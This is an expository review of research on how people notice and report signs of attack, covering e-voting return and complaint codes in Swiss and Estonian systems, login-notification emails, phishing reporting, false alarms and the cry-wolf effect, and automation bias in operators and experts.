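The last point matters most for the guide. A list of things to report means people don't have to judge whether a problem counts, but it could also suggest that problems not on the list don't count.

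### Trust after the manipulation

Election organisers might hesitate to give voters a sheet full of warnings for fear of damaging trust. Hilt and colleagues asked participants to rate the system's trustworthiness, and the risks to the integrity and secrecy of their vote, on five-point scales. They collected these ratings after the honest referendum, after the manipulated election, and after explaining the manipulation.

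Trust fell in all three systems after the manipulated election. People who had detected the manipulation trusted the system much less than those who had missed it. This was also true of the baseline system, where about nine in ten of those who detected the manipulation reported nothing, so their silence does not mean they were unconcerned. They also saw a greater risk to the secrecy of their vote, although neither manipulation had revealed it. They may have concluded that anyone who could change a vote could also read it, or simply felt that something was wrong.

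Before the explanation, the baseline had the highest average trust, though its lead was small enough to be chance. One likely reason is that more of its users had noticed nothing. An election office that relied on surveys of voters' trust could therefore prefer a system in which fewer people discover problems.

After participants learned about the manipulation, average trust recovered somewhat in the system with the guide and fell further in the other two. Hilt and colleagues attribute the recovery to clear instructions about what to do. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. Trust at this stage did not differ significantly across the three systems. The guide's advantage over the same system without it was barely significant, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. Trust also ended lower than it started in every system. The results do not establish that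 a guide restores trust, though they give little reason to think it does lasting damage.

### Was this login yours?

People who receive an email warning of a suspicious login have to decide whether they caused the alert themselves, so these warnings are directly relevant to self-blame. For *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022) collected 72 such emails from real services and wrote a typical one for an experiment. They told participants that the study was about mental rotation, the ability to picture an object from another angle, and had them create an account for the tests.

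A week later, 119 participants received an email about a login they had not made, from Chrome on Windows in California. The email told them to change their password if they did not recognise the login. Only 26 (22%) changed it. Another 110 participants received the email after logging in themselves, and none changed their password.

The 93 people who did nothing gave a wider range of reasons than the voters:

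| Reason for not changing the password | People |
|---|---|
| Could not remember the email | 25 |
| Reacted spontaneously, without much thought | 15 |
| Found the email itself suspicious | 14 |
| Said that the login was their own | 11 |
| Did not understand the email | 8 |
| Did not think the account was valuable | 7 |
| Were unsure how to react | 6 |
| Were tired of such emails | 6 |

Markert and colleagues think the 11 who said the login was theirs probably did so to look better. But some may have been mistaken, because the device and location in the email happened to match those of 10 of the 119 participants. The 14 who distrusted the email had good reason to be careful, since criminals send fake security warnings to steal passwords. People need to believe that an emailed alert is genuine before they will believe what it says.

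Understanding the message was not enough to make people act. When Markert and colleagues asked why the email had arrived, 94 of the 119 correctly said there had been a new login. The researchers had already told them what the study was about, so fewer may have understood when they first received the email. The account also held nothing of value, and people might take more care over their bank or main email account.

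In *Should I Worry?*, Redmiles (2018) studied accounts that people cared about. She analysed interviews with 67 Facebook users in Brazil, Germany, India, the United States and Vietnam whose accounts had recently had a suspicious login. Facebook had blocked access to their accounts until they completed an extra task, such as identifying friends in photographs. She chose only the logins that Facebook's detection system rated most likely to be by someone other than the owner.

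Even so, 29 of the 67 thought they had caused the alert themselves, for example by using a new device, travelling or mistyping their password. Another 31 blamed an attacker, and 7 thought it was a random check or a new measure for everyone. Redmiles could not establish who was right, but people's responses differed greatly depending on what they believed. Of the 31 who suspected an attacker, 21 took a protective step or looked for signs of tampering. According to Redmiles's slides, only 3 of those who blamed themselves acted, and none of the 7 who suspected a routine check did.

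Self-blame could also lead people to fix the wrong thing. Nine users thought they had done something unsafe or against Facebook's rules, and one suspected that Facebook had caught him trading likes with friends. Ten users changed how they behaved on Facebook, for example by no longer adding strangers as friends, and six of these ten thought their own bad behaviour had set off the alert. (The slides' count of three seems to leave out changes of this kind.) If someone had stolen their passwords, these changes would not have kept that person out of their accounts.

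Many people never settled on an explanation. Redmiles judged the explanations of 51 users plausible, excluding the nine who thought they had misbehaved and the seven who suspected a routine check. Of these 51, 27 wavered between several causes or had little confidence in the one they gave. For 21 of those 27, this doubt was a reason to do nothing, while the other six took several precautions at once.

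Some users did not ask for help because they were embarrassed. Of the 44 people who did not look for information, six said that asking would be embarrassing and five said that the matter was private. One user in Vietnam feared looking as if he did not know how to use Facebook. This worry naturally accompanies self-blame, because people who think they caused a problem have to admit a mistake to report it. Of the 23 who did look for help, five used Facebook's help pages and 16 turned to informal sources, mostly friends and family, who can offer advice and reassurance but cannot investigate the login.

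Most login emails do not ask for a report. Of the 72 that Markert and colleagues collected, two-thirds recommended a new password, while 9% had a button for telling the service whether the login was legitimate and 4% suggested contacting support. Sahin, Sahin and Li (2025), in *Was This You?*, examined 21 different notices from popular websites and found that five gave no details of the login, so recipients had nothing to compare with their memory. A new password may protect one account, but the company does not necessarily learn from the change that its alert was right. The 22% who changed their passwords are therefore not comparable with the voters who reported a manipulation, because they responded to the problem without necessarily telling anyone about it.

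### Phishing and fraud

Reporting phishing helps other people more than the person who reports it. Someone who recognises a fake banking page can stay safe by closing it, and reporting it takes extra effort. Hilt and colleagues cite research that found phishing websites receive an average of 27 visits before anyone reports them. That figure does not show how many people recognise a fake and don't report it, because it also includes visitors who believe the page is real.

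Fraud victims usually know something is wrong, so their reporting rates are closer to the share of people who report a problem once they notice it. Hilt and colleagues give rates as low as 13% of victims in Britain and less than 7% in American data. Both figures come from a web page by ThreatMark, a company that sells fraud prevention, and are better evidence that underreporting is common than of its exact rate. Hilt and colleagues also draw on research on phishing and scam messages to explain why people don't report. Like the silent voters, people are unsure whether the problem counts, do not know where to report it, or lack confidence in their own judgement.

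## Trying again, calling for help and reporting to the wrong party

People who act on an anomaly often start by repeating the step that went wrong or looking on the screen for a number to call. Both reactions make sense when a web page freezes, but a wrong return code means the computer may be compromised. An attacker who controls the computer also controls what happens on the second attempt and which phone number the page displays.

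### What voters said they would do

Kulyk and colleagues saw both reactions in their mock parliamentary election, the source of the codes 1780 and 4592. They wanted to improve the Swiss voting materials and had found several faults in the original polling sheet. Its three boxes, joined by arrows, covered the initialisation, confirmation and finalisation codes but left out the return code, so voters could easily forget to compare it between the first two steps. The sheet was unclear about what to do if a code was wrong and had no instructions for a missing one. The improved sheet had eight numbered steps and covered both wrong and missing codes.

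The 128 participants voted on a laboratory computer, some with the original materials and some with the improved ones. In two groups, the website showed a wrong return code. In two others, it replaced the code with a message congratulating the voter on voting.

| Manipulation | Noticed with original materials | Noticed with improved materials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong return code | 16 of 21 | 23 of 23 |
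| Return code removed | 2 of 20 | 9 of 21 |

The counts are more reliable than the paper's percentages. For the second row, the paper reports 9.1% and 43.48%, but the counts give 10% and 42.9% and reproduce the paper's significance test (p = 0.02). The improved materials helped people notice both manipulations, although more than half of the people who had them still missed the removed code.

The experimenters then asked everyone who had noticed a problem what they would do in a real election. Some said they would log in and try to vote again. Others said they would call support, as the improved sheet told them to do. But in the groups with a wrong code, the manipulated website had a "Support" button with a different phone number from the one on the sheet. When the experimenters asked which number they would use, several people chose the one on the website, which in a real attack would probably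 have connected them to the attacker.

Kulyk and colleagues do not say how many people gave each answer, and the answers are predictions, since nobody had to make a call. The answers still show that a person can notice a wrong code and want to report it without the election office finding out.

### Why a second attempt can hide an attack

Suppose the voter who saw 4592 logs in again and chooses the SPD. If her computer alters every vote, 4592 appears again and she has good reason to complain. Kulyk and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid this by altering only her first vote. Her second vote then goes through unchanged, the website displays 1780, and she probably decides she clicked on the wrong line the first time.

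Her second attempt is a poor test of the computer, though she may think of it as one. The right code will almost certainly appear if she misclicked the first time, and it will also appear if the computer was set to alter her vote only once. Seeing it therefore gives her almost no reason to favour one explanation over the other. At the rates assumed earlier, 5 misclicks and 1 altered vote per 1,000 voters, the chance that an attacker caused her wrong code is one in six before the second attempt and still about one in six afterwards. The right code rules out only a computer that alters her vote every time, which a careful attacker would not use.

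A voter who sees a wrong code and votes again corrects her own vote, but this doesn't help people who never compared their codes. If an attacker alters 1,000 votes and 300 voters notice and simply vote again, 700 altered votes remain and the election office has heard nothing. If 30 of those 300 had also reported the wrong code, the office would have 30 reports to compare.

Retrying works well for a slip of the finger or a dropped connection, because neither depends on whether the voter is checking. It also protects against an attack if the voter makes the second attempt by a route the attacker does not control, such as another computer or a paper ballot.

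Under the Swiss Federal Chancellery's ordinance on electronic voting, the *Verordnung der BK über die elektronische Stimmabgabe*, a voter can use her login details for only one electronic vote, but she can still vote on paper until she enters her confirmation code. A voter who switches to paper after seeing a wrong code should still report it, because her paper ballot won't show why she gave up on voting electronically.

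### Repeat voting in Estonia

Estonia lets internet voters vote again as many times as they wish during the online voting period and counts only the last vote, according to Valimised.ee, the country's official election website. A paper vote overrides any internet vote, and since 2021 they have also been able to vote on paper on election Sunday, after online voting has closed.

Trying again has sometimes been the right response in Estonia's online voting. In 2023, outdated register data meant that some early voters saw the electoral district of their previous address. ERR News, the English service of Estonia's public broadcaster, reports in *Voter roll updates not in system by start of online voting* that an election official recommended that they vote again. In the 2021 local elections, officials had entered the wrong start time, so the voting application told the first 900 voters that they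 had cast only a test vote. ERR News' *E-voting glitch which gave first 900 voters inaccurate information fixed* reports that those votes were valid and that the voters could vote again anyway. Officials already knew the cause of both faults, so they lost no information when voters tried again without reporting the problem.

A voter whose own check fails is in a different position, because she may be the only person who knows. Valimised.ee's *Checking of an i-vote* explains that she can check her vote up to three times. If the phone app displays an error message, she should take these steps:

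1. Vote again on the same computer and check again, to exclude human error.
2. Try voting on another computer and check that vote.
3. If checks with the same computer or phone fail repeatedly, email or telephone the elections manager.

This order spares officials many calls about badly scanned QR codes. But if an attacker interferes only with the first attempt, the voter stops at the first step, which doesn't include an instruction to report what happened. The steps also cover only error messages. The page has no instructions for what to do if the app displays another candidate's name, which is the clearest sign of vote tampering.

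In their review of complaint procedures, Hilt and colleagues found another Estonian page, for voters who do not trust their computer. According to the page, these voters can vote again, and should go to the police if something is really wrong. A voter who thinks she may have misclicked is unlikely to go to the police.

Officials who watch for an unusual number of repeat votes could still miss an attack. In 2021, 23,600 of almost 274,000 internet voters (nearly 9%) voted more than once, according to ERR News' *Almost 2,000 people 'canceled' e-vote with paper ballot*. If an attacker had altered 1% of the votes, and 5% of the affected voters had noticed and voted again, there would have been about 140 extra repeat voters, an increase of 0.6%. That would be very hard to distinguish from the usual variation.

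Repeat voting can even help an attacker. *Individual Verifiability and Revoting in the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Pereira, 2022) describes an attack that uses it to defeat the voter's check. The attacker has to compromise only the voting application on the voter's computer, not the phone app or the election servers. The attack works because the phone app checks one vote at a time, while only the last vote counts.

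### A complaint with a receipt

A voter who reports a problem needs to know that her report arrived. She can't be sure of this if she sends an email from a compromised computer, because the attacker can block the message and display a fake reply. Yet Hilt and colleagues found that election authorities mostly rely on email and telephone. In the 2023 German social insurance elections, voters had only a general email address for reporting problems.

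The Gesellschaft für Informatik has a better procedure. Its members can revoke a suspect online vote by email, and the association then cancels the vote and posts them new voting papers. The arrival of the papers confirms that the association received the email. But the post takes time in both directions, so a voter abroad may not receive the papers in time to use them.

Hilt and colleagues designed a faster receipt by adding two codes to the sheet that voters receive by post. To complain, a voter types in the complaint code and should get back the complaint return code.

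1. A voter who sees a wrong return code, or none, takes a device that she has not used for voting and opens the complaint website at the address on her sheet.
2. She types in her complaint code, which has 24 characters on the sample sheet.
3. If the complaint reaches the election's independent servers, they generate the complaint return code together and the website displays it.
4. She compares this code with the one on her sheet. If it is wrong or missing, she switches to another device and complains again.

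A compromised computer can intercept the complaint code, but it cannot work out the reply. The sample reply has eight digits, so a random guess has a one in 100 million chance of being right. The method depends on the same honest parties as return codes do. The voter also needs one device that the attacker does not control, possibly a friend's or relative's. A matching code proves that the servers have received her complaint, but no code can guarantee the diligent investigation by officials that the sheet also promises.

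### Testing the complaint code

The researchers tested the mechanism in the experiment mentioned earlier, a mock European election in which the website withheld 150 people's return codes. The first round ran normally. Participants then heard that the researchers were revising the system in response to their feedback, and about three weeks later a second packet of voting materials arrived for the manipulated round.

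One group used the existing Swiss method, and a second used it with complaint codes. The third had complaint codes but no confirmation or finalisation codes, so its voting ended with the return code. The sheets in all three groups gave the address of a complaint website and told voters to open it on a device they had not voted with.

The "File Complaint" button on the manipulated page led to a fake complaint website that looked just like the real one. Participants who typed the correct address into the device they had voted on reached the same fake site. The site thanked participants for their complaint and told them that a review had found no problem. In the two groups with a confirmation step, it also told them to go back and enter their confirmation code.

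| Method | People | Noticed | Tried to complain | Succeeded at first attempt | Succeeded after first being deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss method | 50 | 18 (36%) | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Swiss method with complaint codes | 52 | 23 (44%) | 22 | 7 | 9 |
| Complaint codes, no confirmation step | 48 | 26 (54%) | 26 | 11 | 8 |

(For the Swiss method, success means only that the participant complained from a second device, because that group had no complaint return code to prove that a complaint had arrived.)

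The three detection rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.19). Hilt and colleagues suggest that people in the first two groups may have expected the missing code to appear later, because they still had other codes to deal with. One participant who noticed the code was missing but did not complain said the box for the confirmation code had been a distraction. The explanation is plausible, but a larger experiment would first have to show that the rates differ.

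### How deceived voters recovered

The complaint code made no difference to where people complained first. Of those who tried to complain, 6 of 16 without the code and 18 of 48 with it used a second device straight away, which is 37.5% in both cases. Most people in every group went first to the fake website, even though they were holding a sheet with instructions to change devices.

What happened next depended on whether they were expecting a reply. The ten deceived people in the group without complaint codes had noticed the attack and tried to report it, but then read that a review had found no problem. They had nothing to compare with that message, and all ten went back and entered their confirmation codes, which completed the attack.

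Thirty of the people with complaint codes complained to the fake website first. It gave them the same reassurance but could not display the code printed on their sheets. Seventeen of the 30 noticed this, changed devices and complained again, this time successfully. The other 13 did not, and all six of them who had a confirmation step entered their confirmation codes.

Of the 48 people who tried to complain with a complaint code, 35 (73%) succeeded. Hilt and colleagues describe 73% as the share of those who detected the manipulation, but 49 people detected it, so that share is 71%. Among everyone exposed, 35 of the 100 people with complaint codes reported the manipulation, compared with 6 of the 50 (12%) without them. Part of this gap comes from higher detection rates in the groups with codes, and those higher rates may be due to chance, so only the recoveries can be attributed to the codes.

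These 30 people had already noticed one missing code, so they were probably more attentive than most. That may help explain why so many recovered, since people are generally poor at noticing a missing signal, such as a complaint return code that never arrives. Their sheet also explained that a missing reply might mean they had used the device they had voted on, and told them to switch to another and complain again. The group without complaint codes had no such second prompt. The experiment therefore tested the code and the instruction together, and a code without the instruction might work less well.

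The sample is also small, so a result of 17 out of 30 is compatible with a true recovery rate of about 39% to 73%. The researchers identified second devices by their browser characteristics, a method that can occasionally mistake one device for another. They also recruited only people with at least two devices and told them to read all the materials carefully, whereas real voters will often read less.

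Hilt and colleagues recommend adopting complaint codes and dropping the Swiss confirmation and finalisation codes. In the honest election, voting took an average of 38 seconds without the confirmation step and more than 100 seconds with it. The case for complaint codes is good, but the case for dropping confirmation is weaker, because the confirmation step lets an uneasy voter stop an altered vote by closing the browser. Without that step, the altered vote stands unless the voter complains successfully, and seven of the 26 people who tried to complain in the group without it never got through. However, the step protects only voters who stop, and 16 people in the two groups that had it gave the attacker their codes after noticing that something was wrong.

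### What Swiss voters are told to do

The Swiss ordinance requires the voting procedure to ask voters to check their codes and report any doubts to the canton. This threshold is helpfully low, since a voter who suspects she made a mistake herself can still have doubts. But of the channels the ordinance lets the voting protocol use, the only one through which a voter can send anything runs through her own device, which the ordinance treats as untrustworthy. A report by telephone or email is therefore outside the protocol and lacks the proof of receipt that a complaint code would give.

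Instructions don't help if an attacker can rewrite them. In 2023 Andreas Kuster, a Swiss computer scientist living abroad, received his voting papers from the canton of St Gallen and found that they did not explain how to check the return codes. The explanation was only on the voting website. *Switzerland’s e-voting system has predictable implementation blunder*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how he exploited this on his own computer. He made a browser plug-in that changed the page to ask the voter to type in the codes from her sheet. The website had no access to the codes on the paper, so typing them in checked nothing. A voter following these instructions would have believed that she had completed the check.

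A leaflet from Kanton Thurgau (2024) now warns against this trick. It tells voters never to enter the return codes on the voting website, and to contact the helpdesk if the website displays wrong codes. Kanton St.Gallen has also put the procedure in a separate document, *Anleitung für die elektronische Stimmabgabe* (2026), which tells voters to compare the codes and, if they differ, to stop voting and contact the helpdesk. It adds that the information there and on the polling card takes precedence over any other. A voter who remembers that rule has a reason to distrust a page stating that the code has been checked for her, and to call the phone number on the paper if the screen displays a different number.

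St Gallen's instructions leave more for the voter to work out than the sheets in the complaint experiment did. They ask whether the displayed codes match those on the polling card, but do not explain what to do if no code appears. They list an email address beside the telephone number, but do not warn the voter against writing from the computer she used to vote. The helpdesk is open on weekdays from 8.30 to 11.30 and from 14.00 to 16.00. A voter who sees the wrong code on a Saturday evening has to leave her vote unconfirmed and remember to call on Monday.

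## How false alarms change the decision to respond

Whether that voter calls on Monday depends partly on how likely she thinks an attack is and how much trouble the call would be. People who receive alerts often have to weigh a possible loss against the definite trouble of responding, without knowing whether the alert is true.

### When it pays to act

Suppose an alarm in a chemical plant indicates that a reactor is overheating. Stopping the production line costs £10,000. If the reactor really is overheating and nobody stops the line, the damage will cost £200,000.

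Let p be the alarm's positive predictive value, the probability that it is true. Let L be the loss that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting. Ignoring the alarm costs L with probability p, or p × L on average. Acting costs C whether the alarm is true or false. So acting is cheaper on average when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

In the plant, the threshold is £10,000 ÷ £200,000, or 5%. If only one alarm in 50 is true, which is roughly the rate for the detector described earlier, ignoring an alarm costs £4,000 on average and stopping the line costs £10,000. An operator with no other options should ignore every alarm, including the true ones. If the damage would cost £2 million, she should stop the line every time.

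Whether an alert is worth responding to also depends on whose losses are counted. A voter who reports a wrong code spends her own effort on the call, but most of the benefit goes to other voters.

A third option is often to check before acting. Suppose the operator can read a second thermometer, which takes £500 worth of her time and always gives the right answer.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is true | Cost if it is false | Average cost when 2% are true |
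|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | £200,000 | £0 | £4,000 |
| Stop the line | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Check, and stop only if needed | £10,500 | £500 | £700 |

Checking is by far the cheapest response, even though 49 checks in 50 find nothing. If a check costs K, checking first costs K + p × C on average. This is less than the cost of acting at once when K < (1 − p) × C, and less than the cost of ignoring the alarm when K < p × (L − C). With the plant's figures, checking is best whenever the probability that the alarm is true is between about 0.3% and 95%. Even if the thermometer missed one real fault in five, the average cost would rise to £1,460, still much less than £4,000.

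Checking is less worthwhile when the operator is busy. If reading the thermometer takes her away from other work worth £5,000, checking costs £5,200 on average, and ignoring the alarm is again the cheapest response.

### Crying wolf

Alarm designers also weigh missed faults against false alarms, and usually consider a missed fault much worse. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in safety-critical workplaces to this fail-safe approach. Designers set the threshold so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm. Operators then find that most alarms are false, lose trust in them, and respond slowly or not at all.

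The cry-wolf effect, the subject of Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984), is the tendency to respond less to alarms after earlier ones prove false. It differs from habituation, in which repeated signals weaken the response whether they are true or false.

The effect does not seem to grow steadily with the share of false alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

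By the rule above, someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones should respond either to all of them or to none. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested how people responded when 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. About 90% of participants instead roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a strategy called probability matching. About 10% responded to all alarms or none.

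Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true can reduce accuracy. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. A person who responds to a random 75% is right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching makes more sense for someone who can partly tell which alarms are true, or who suspects that the rate may change.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarms on 56 students in a simulated chemical plant. Containers passed a quality check about six times a minute, and a red light warned that one might be faulty. The students had five seconds to send the container for reworking or let it pass, while doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, so responding to alarms was the better choice only if more than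 half of them were true.

The alarm system had the same hit rate (80%) and false-alarm rate (40%) throughout. The researchers varied only how common faults were, from 5% to 81% of containers, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. Students practised with feedback on 100 containers and then saw the exact figures for their system.

When at least 70% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all of them. When 50% or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. The average response rates in these groups looked like almost perfect probability matching, in which people respond to the same share of alarms as are true, but the averages came largely from mixing people who ignored nearly everything with people who did not.

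Ignoring the alarms when most were false was a sensible way to earn points, and it left more time for the arithmetic. The students who responded to some of the alarms responded slightly more often than matching would predict. When 10% of alarms were true, for example, they responded to 20%. They may have been reluctant to ignore an alarm completely, even when they knew it was probably false.

### When people can check

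In their next three experiments, Manzey and colleagues let participants check a container before deciding. The check always gave the right answer but took about eight seconds, during which participants could not do the arithmetic. One experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. Another kept the eight-second check but added a third task, exchanging coolant in a sequence of steps.

The table shows the most common response to an alarm in each experiment.

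| Share of alarms that were true | No check possible (56 people) | 8-second check (80) | 14-second check (60) | 8-second check and a third task (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | About evenly split | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Act | Check | Check | Act |
| 90% | Act | Act | Act | Act |

Being able to check alarms nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. With the eight-second check, nobody in the two groups with the fewest true alarms ignored more than 90% of alarms. These groups made the right decision after 95% to 98% of alarms, compared with 82% to 87% in the two groups with the most true alarms. The less reliable alarms led to better decisions because people checked them instead of acting immediately.

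A longer check made little difference, but the cry-wolf effect returned when participants were given the third task. They then ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, and acted on most without checking when 70% were true. This is close to what the decision rule predicts for busy people, who should check only the alarms they are least sure about. However, each group had only 12 people, who divided their time between a fixed set of simple tasks.

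Some of the checking was probably excessive. In the group with 10% true alarms, the system raised about 42 alarms per 100 containers, of which about four were true. Checking every alarm rather than ignoring them all would have caught those four faults, worth 16 points. But in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, participants completed about 14 fewer arithmetic orders than similar groups had without the check, and so lost about 21 points. This is a rough comparison between different groups. By the same calculation, checking gained far more points than it lost when 30% of alarms were true, since there were about 14 faults to catch.

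Participants also tolerated one error more than the other, although the penalties were equal. When 90% of alarms were true, they often accepted a one-in-ten risk of reworking a sound container. When 10% were true, they checked nearly every alarm to avoid the same risk of letting a faulty container through. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant scenario made faults seem more serious, or that people generally prefer errors caused by following an alarm to errors caused by ignoring one. In a real plant, where a missed fault can do far more harm than a false alarm, the extra caution could be right.

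These results apply best to alarms that people can check quickly and conclusively. Acting was also unusually easy here, since it took only a couple of clicks. People might follow alarms less readily if they had to shut down a production line or evacuate a building.

### Do false alarms also make people distrust silence?

False alarms give people a reason to doubt an alarm when it sounds, but not to doubt that all is well when it is silent, because a system can raise many false alarms without missing a fault. Joachim Meyer therefore argued that false alarms should mainly reduce compliance (responding when an alarm sounds), while missed faults should mainly reduce reliance (assuming all is well when no alarm sounds).

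In an experiment with simulated drone flights, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found that missed faults affected only reliance, as Meyer's argument predicts, but false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance. Their measures were not sensitive enough to be conclusive, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley ran a more demanding test with 32 students, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read.

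A quarter of the students had no help with the gauge. The others had an aid that was always right, one that raised false alarms, or one that missed failures. In 80 trials, half of which had a failure, each imperfect aid made 32 errors. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Alerts that were right | Silences that were right | Tracking error | Response time after a true alert |
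|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 131 | – |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 98 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 243 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 182 | 0.37 s |

(The report prints the two lowest tracking errors the other way round, which contradicts its own description of the results.)

False alarms made students about four times slower to respond to a true alert, while misses did not slow them. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid also tracked the target worse before any alert came. They seem to have kept watching the gauge, even though silence from this aid always meant that the gauge was fine and they could have ignored it until they heard an alert.

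The students may have been watching because they expected to have to read the gauge, since the aid raised an alert in 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but point out that such preparation should have made the students faster after an alert, and they were slower. Another possibility is that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system.

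The researchers conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. The evidence supports this well for detecting failures, where students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower and less accurate. For tracking, the difference between the two imperfect aids could be due to chance. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* also reports that people in simulated baggage screening found targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one.

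Participants in experiments by Manzey and colleagues relied heavily on the absence of an alarm as long as it was nearly always right, however many false alarms the system raised. But the experiments could not cleanly separate the effect of false alarms from that of misses, because when faults became more common, false alarms made up a smaller share of alarms and misses made up a larger share of silences.

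Their participants were, however, very sensitive to missed faults when they could check. When the share of silences that correctly indicated no fault fell from 98% to 93%, the share of silent cases they checked rose from almost none to about 40%. When they also had the third task to do, they checked only about 9%. A busy person may therefore notice that a system misses faults but be unable to do much about it.

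### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get frequent false alarms, and ignoring a true one could be disastrous. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined whether real controllers showed a cry-wolf effect. They used radar data around 497 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close. Of the alerts, 47% were false.

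Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. In many cases, they had acted before the alert came. They were watching the aircraft themselves, so the alerts mostly gave them information they already had.

This is good evidence that false alarms don't inevitably lead to neglect. It also fits the laboratory results, because controllers can check an alert against the radar screen, and 53% of their alerts were true, which is above the level at which Getty's participants slowed down. It is weaker evidence about systems whose alerts are almost always false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts issued over 11 months by a system in West Africa and classified 313 (99.4%) as false, so controllers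 there had far less reason to respond quickly.

The rate of unnecessary alerts also varies with the type of alert and how researchers define "unnecessary". Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts on en-route flights were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low.

Results from studies of drivers are also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less when a collision warning raised more false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In its own experiment, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were reliable, perhaps because drivers who can see the road prefer to judge for themselves.

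### Automation bias

People can also trust an automated system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output and neglect information that contradicts it. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction or alert, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target, watching four gauges and pressing buttons as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always right, but the aid could be wrong.

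The aid failed to mention six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Of the six events it did not mention, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the screen. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of the wrong instructions, and nine followed all six.

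The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and lost about six when it was wrong. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong about one time in five. That calculation counts every event equally, but in a real cockpit one wrong response could matter more than many right ones.

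Students thought the aid notified them of 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its reliability does not explain these errors. Those who felt that it had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They may have failed to look at the gauges, or looked and given more weight to the aid.

Acting without checking is sometimes reasonable. If 94% of instructions are right, the decision rule favours checking only when the loss from checking is less than 6% of the loss from acting. The students had little to lose by pressing the wrong button, so some of their commission errors may have come from a reasonable decision to save effort. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related experiment in which airline pilots' behaviour is harder to defend. A warning system in a flight simulator falsely announced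 an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they could have checked five other indicators. They said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce errors. In another experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. Pairs made as many omission and commission errors as individuals did. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

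Omission errors can also follow an explicit all-clear. In *The message matters*, participants searched images for cancers with computer-aided detection. They missed more cancers when the system displayed "No Recall" than when it displayed "Recall". The green tick that marked the check as complete may similarly have given voters a reason to stop looking.

### Recent evidence from experts and AI advice

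Estimates of automation bias depend heavily on the participants and their task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Online workers who want to finish quickly have little reason to check advice, so their results probably exaggerate how often experts would follow a wrong alert at work.

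Wrong automated advice can mislead experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software increased the risk of an incorrect judgement by 26% in relative terms, so a risk of 20% would become about 25%. The study also describes a stricter measure, which excludes errors people would have made anyway by counting only cases where someone makes a correct judgement and then changes it after seeing wrong advice.

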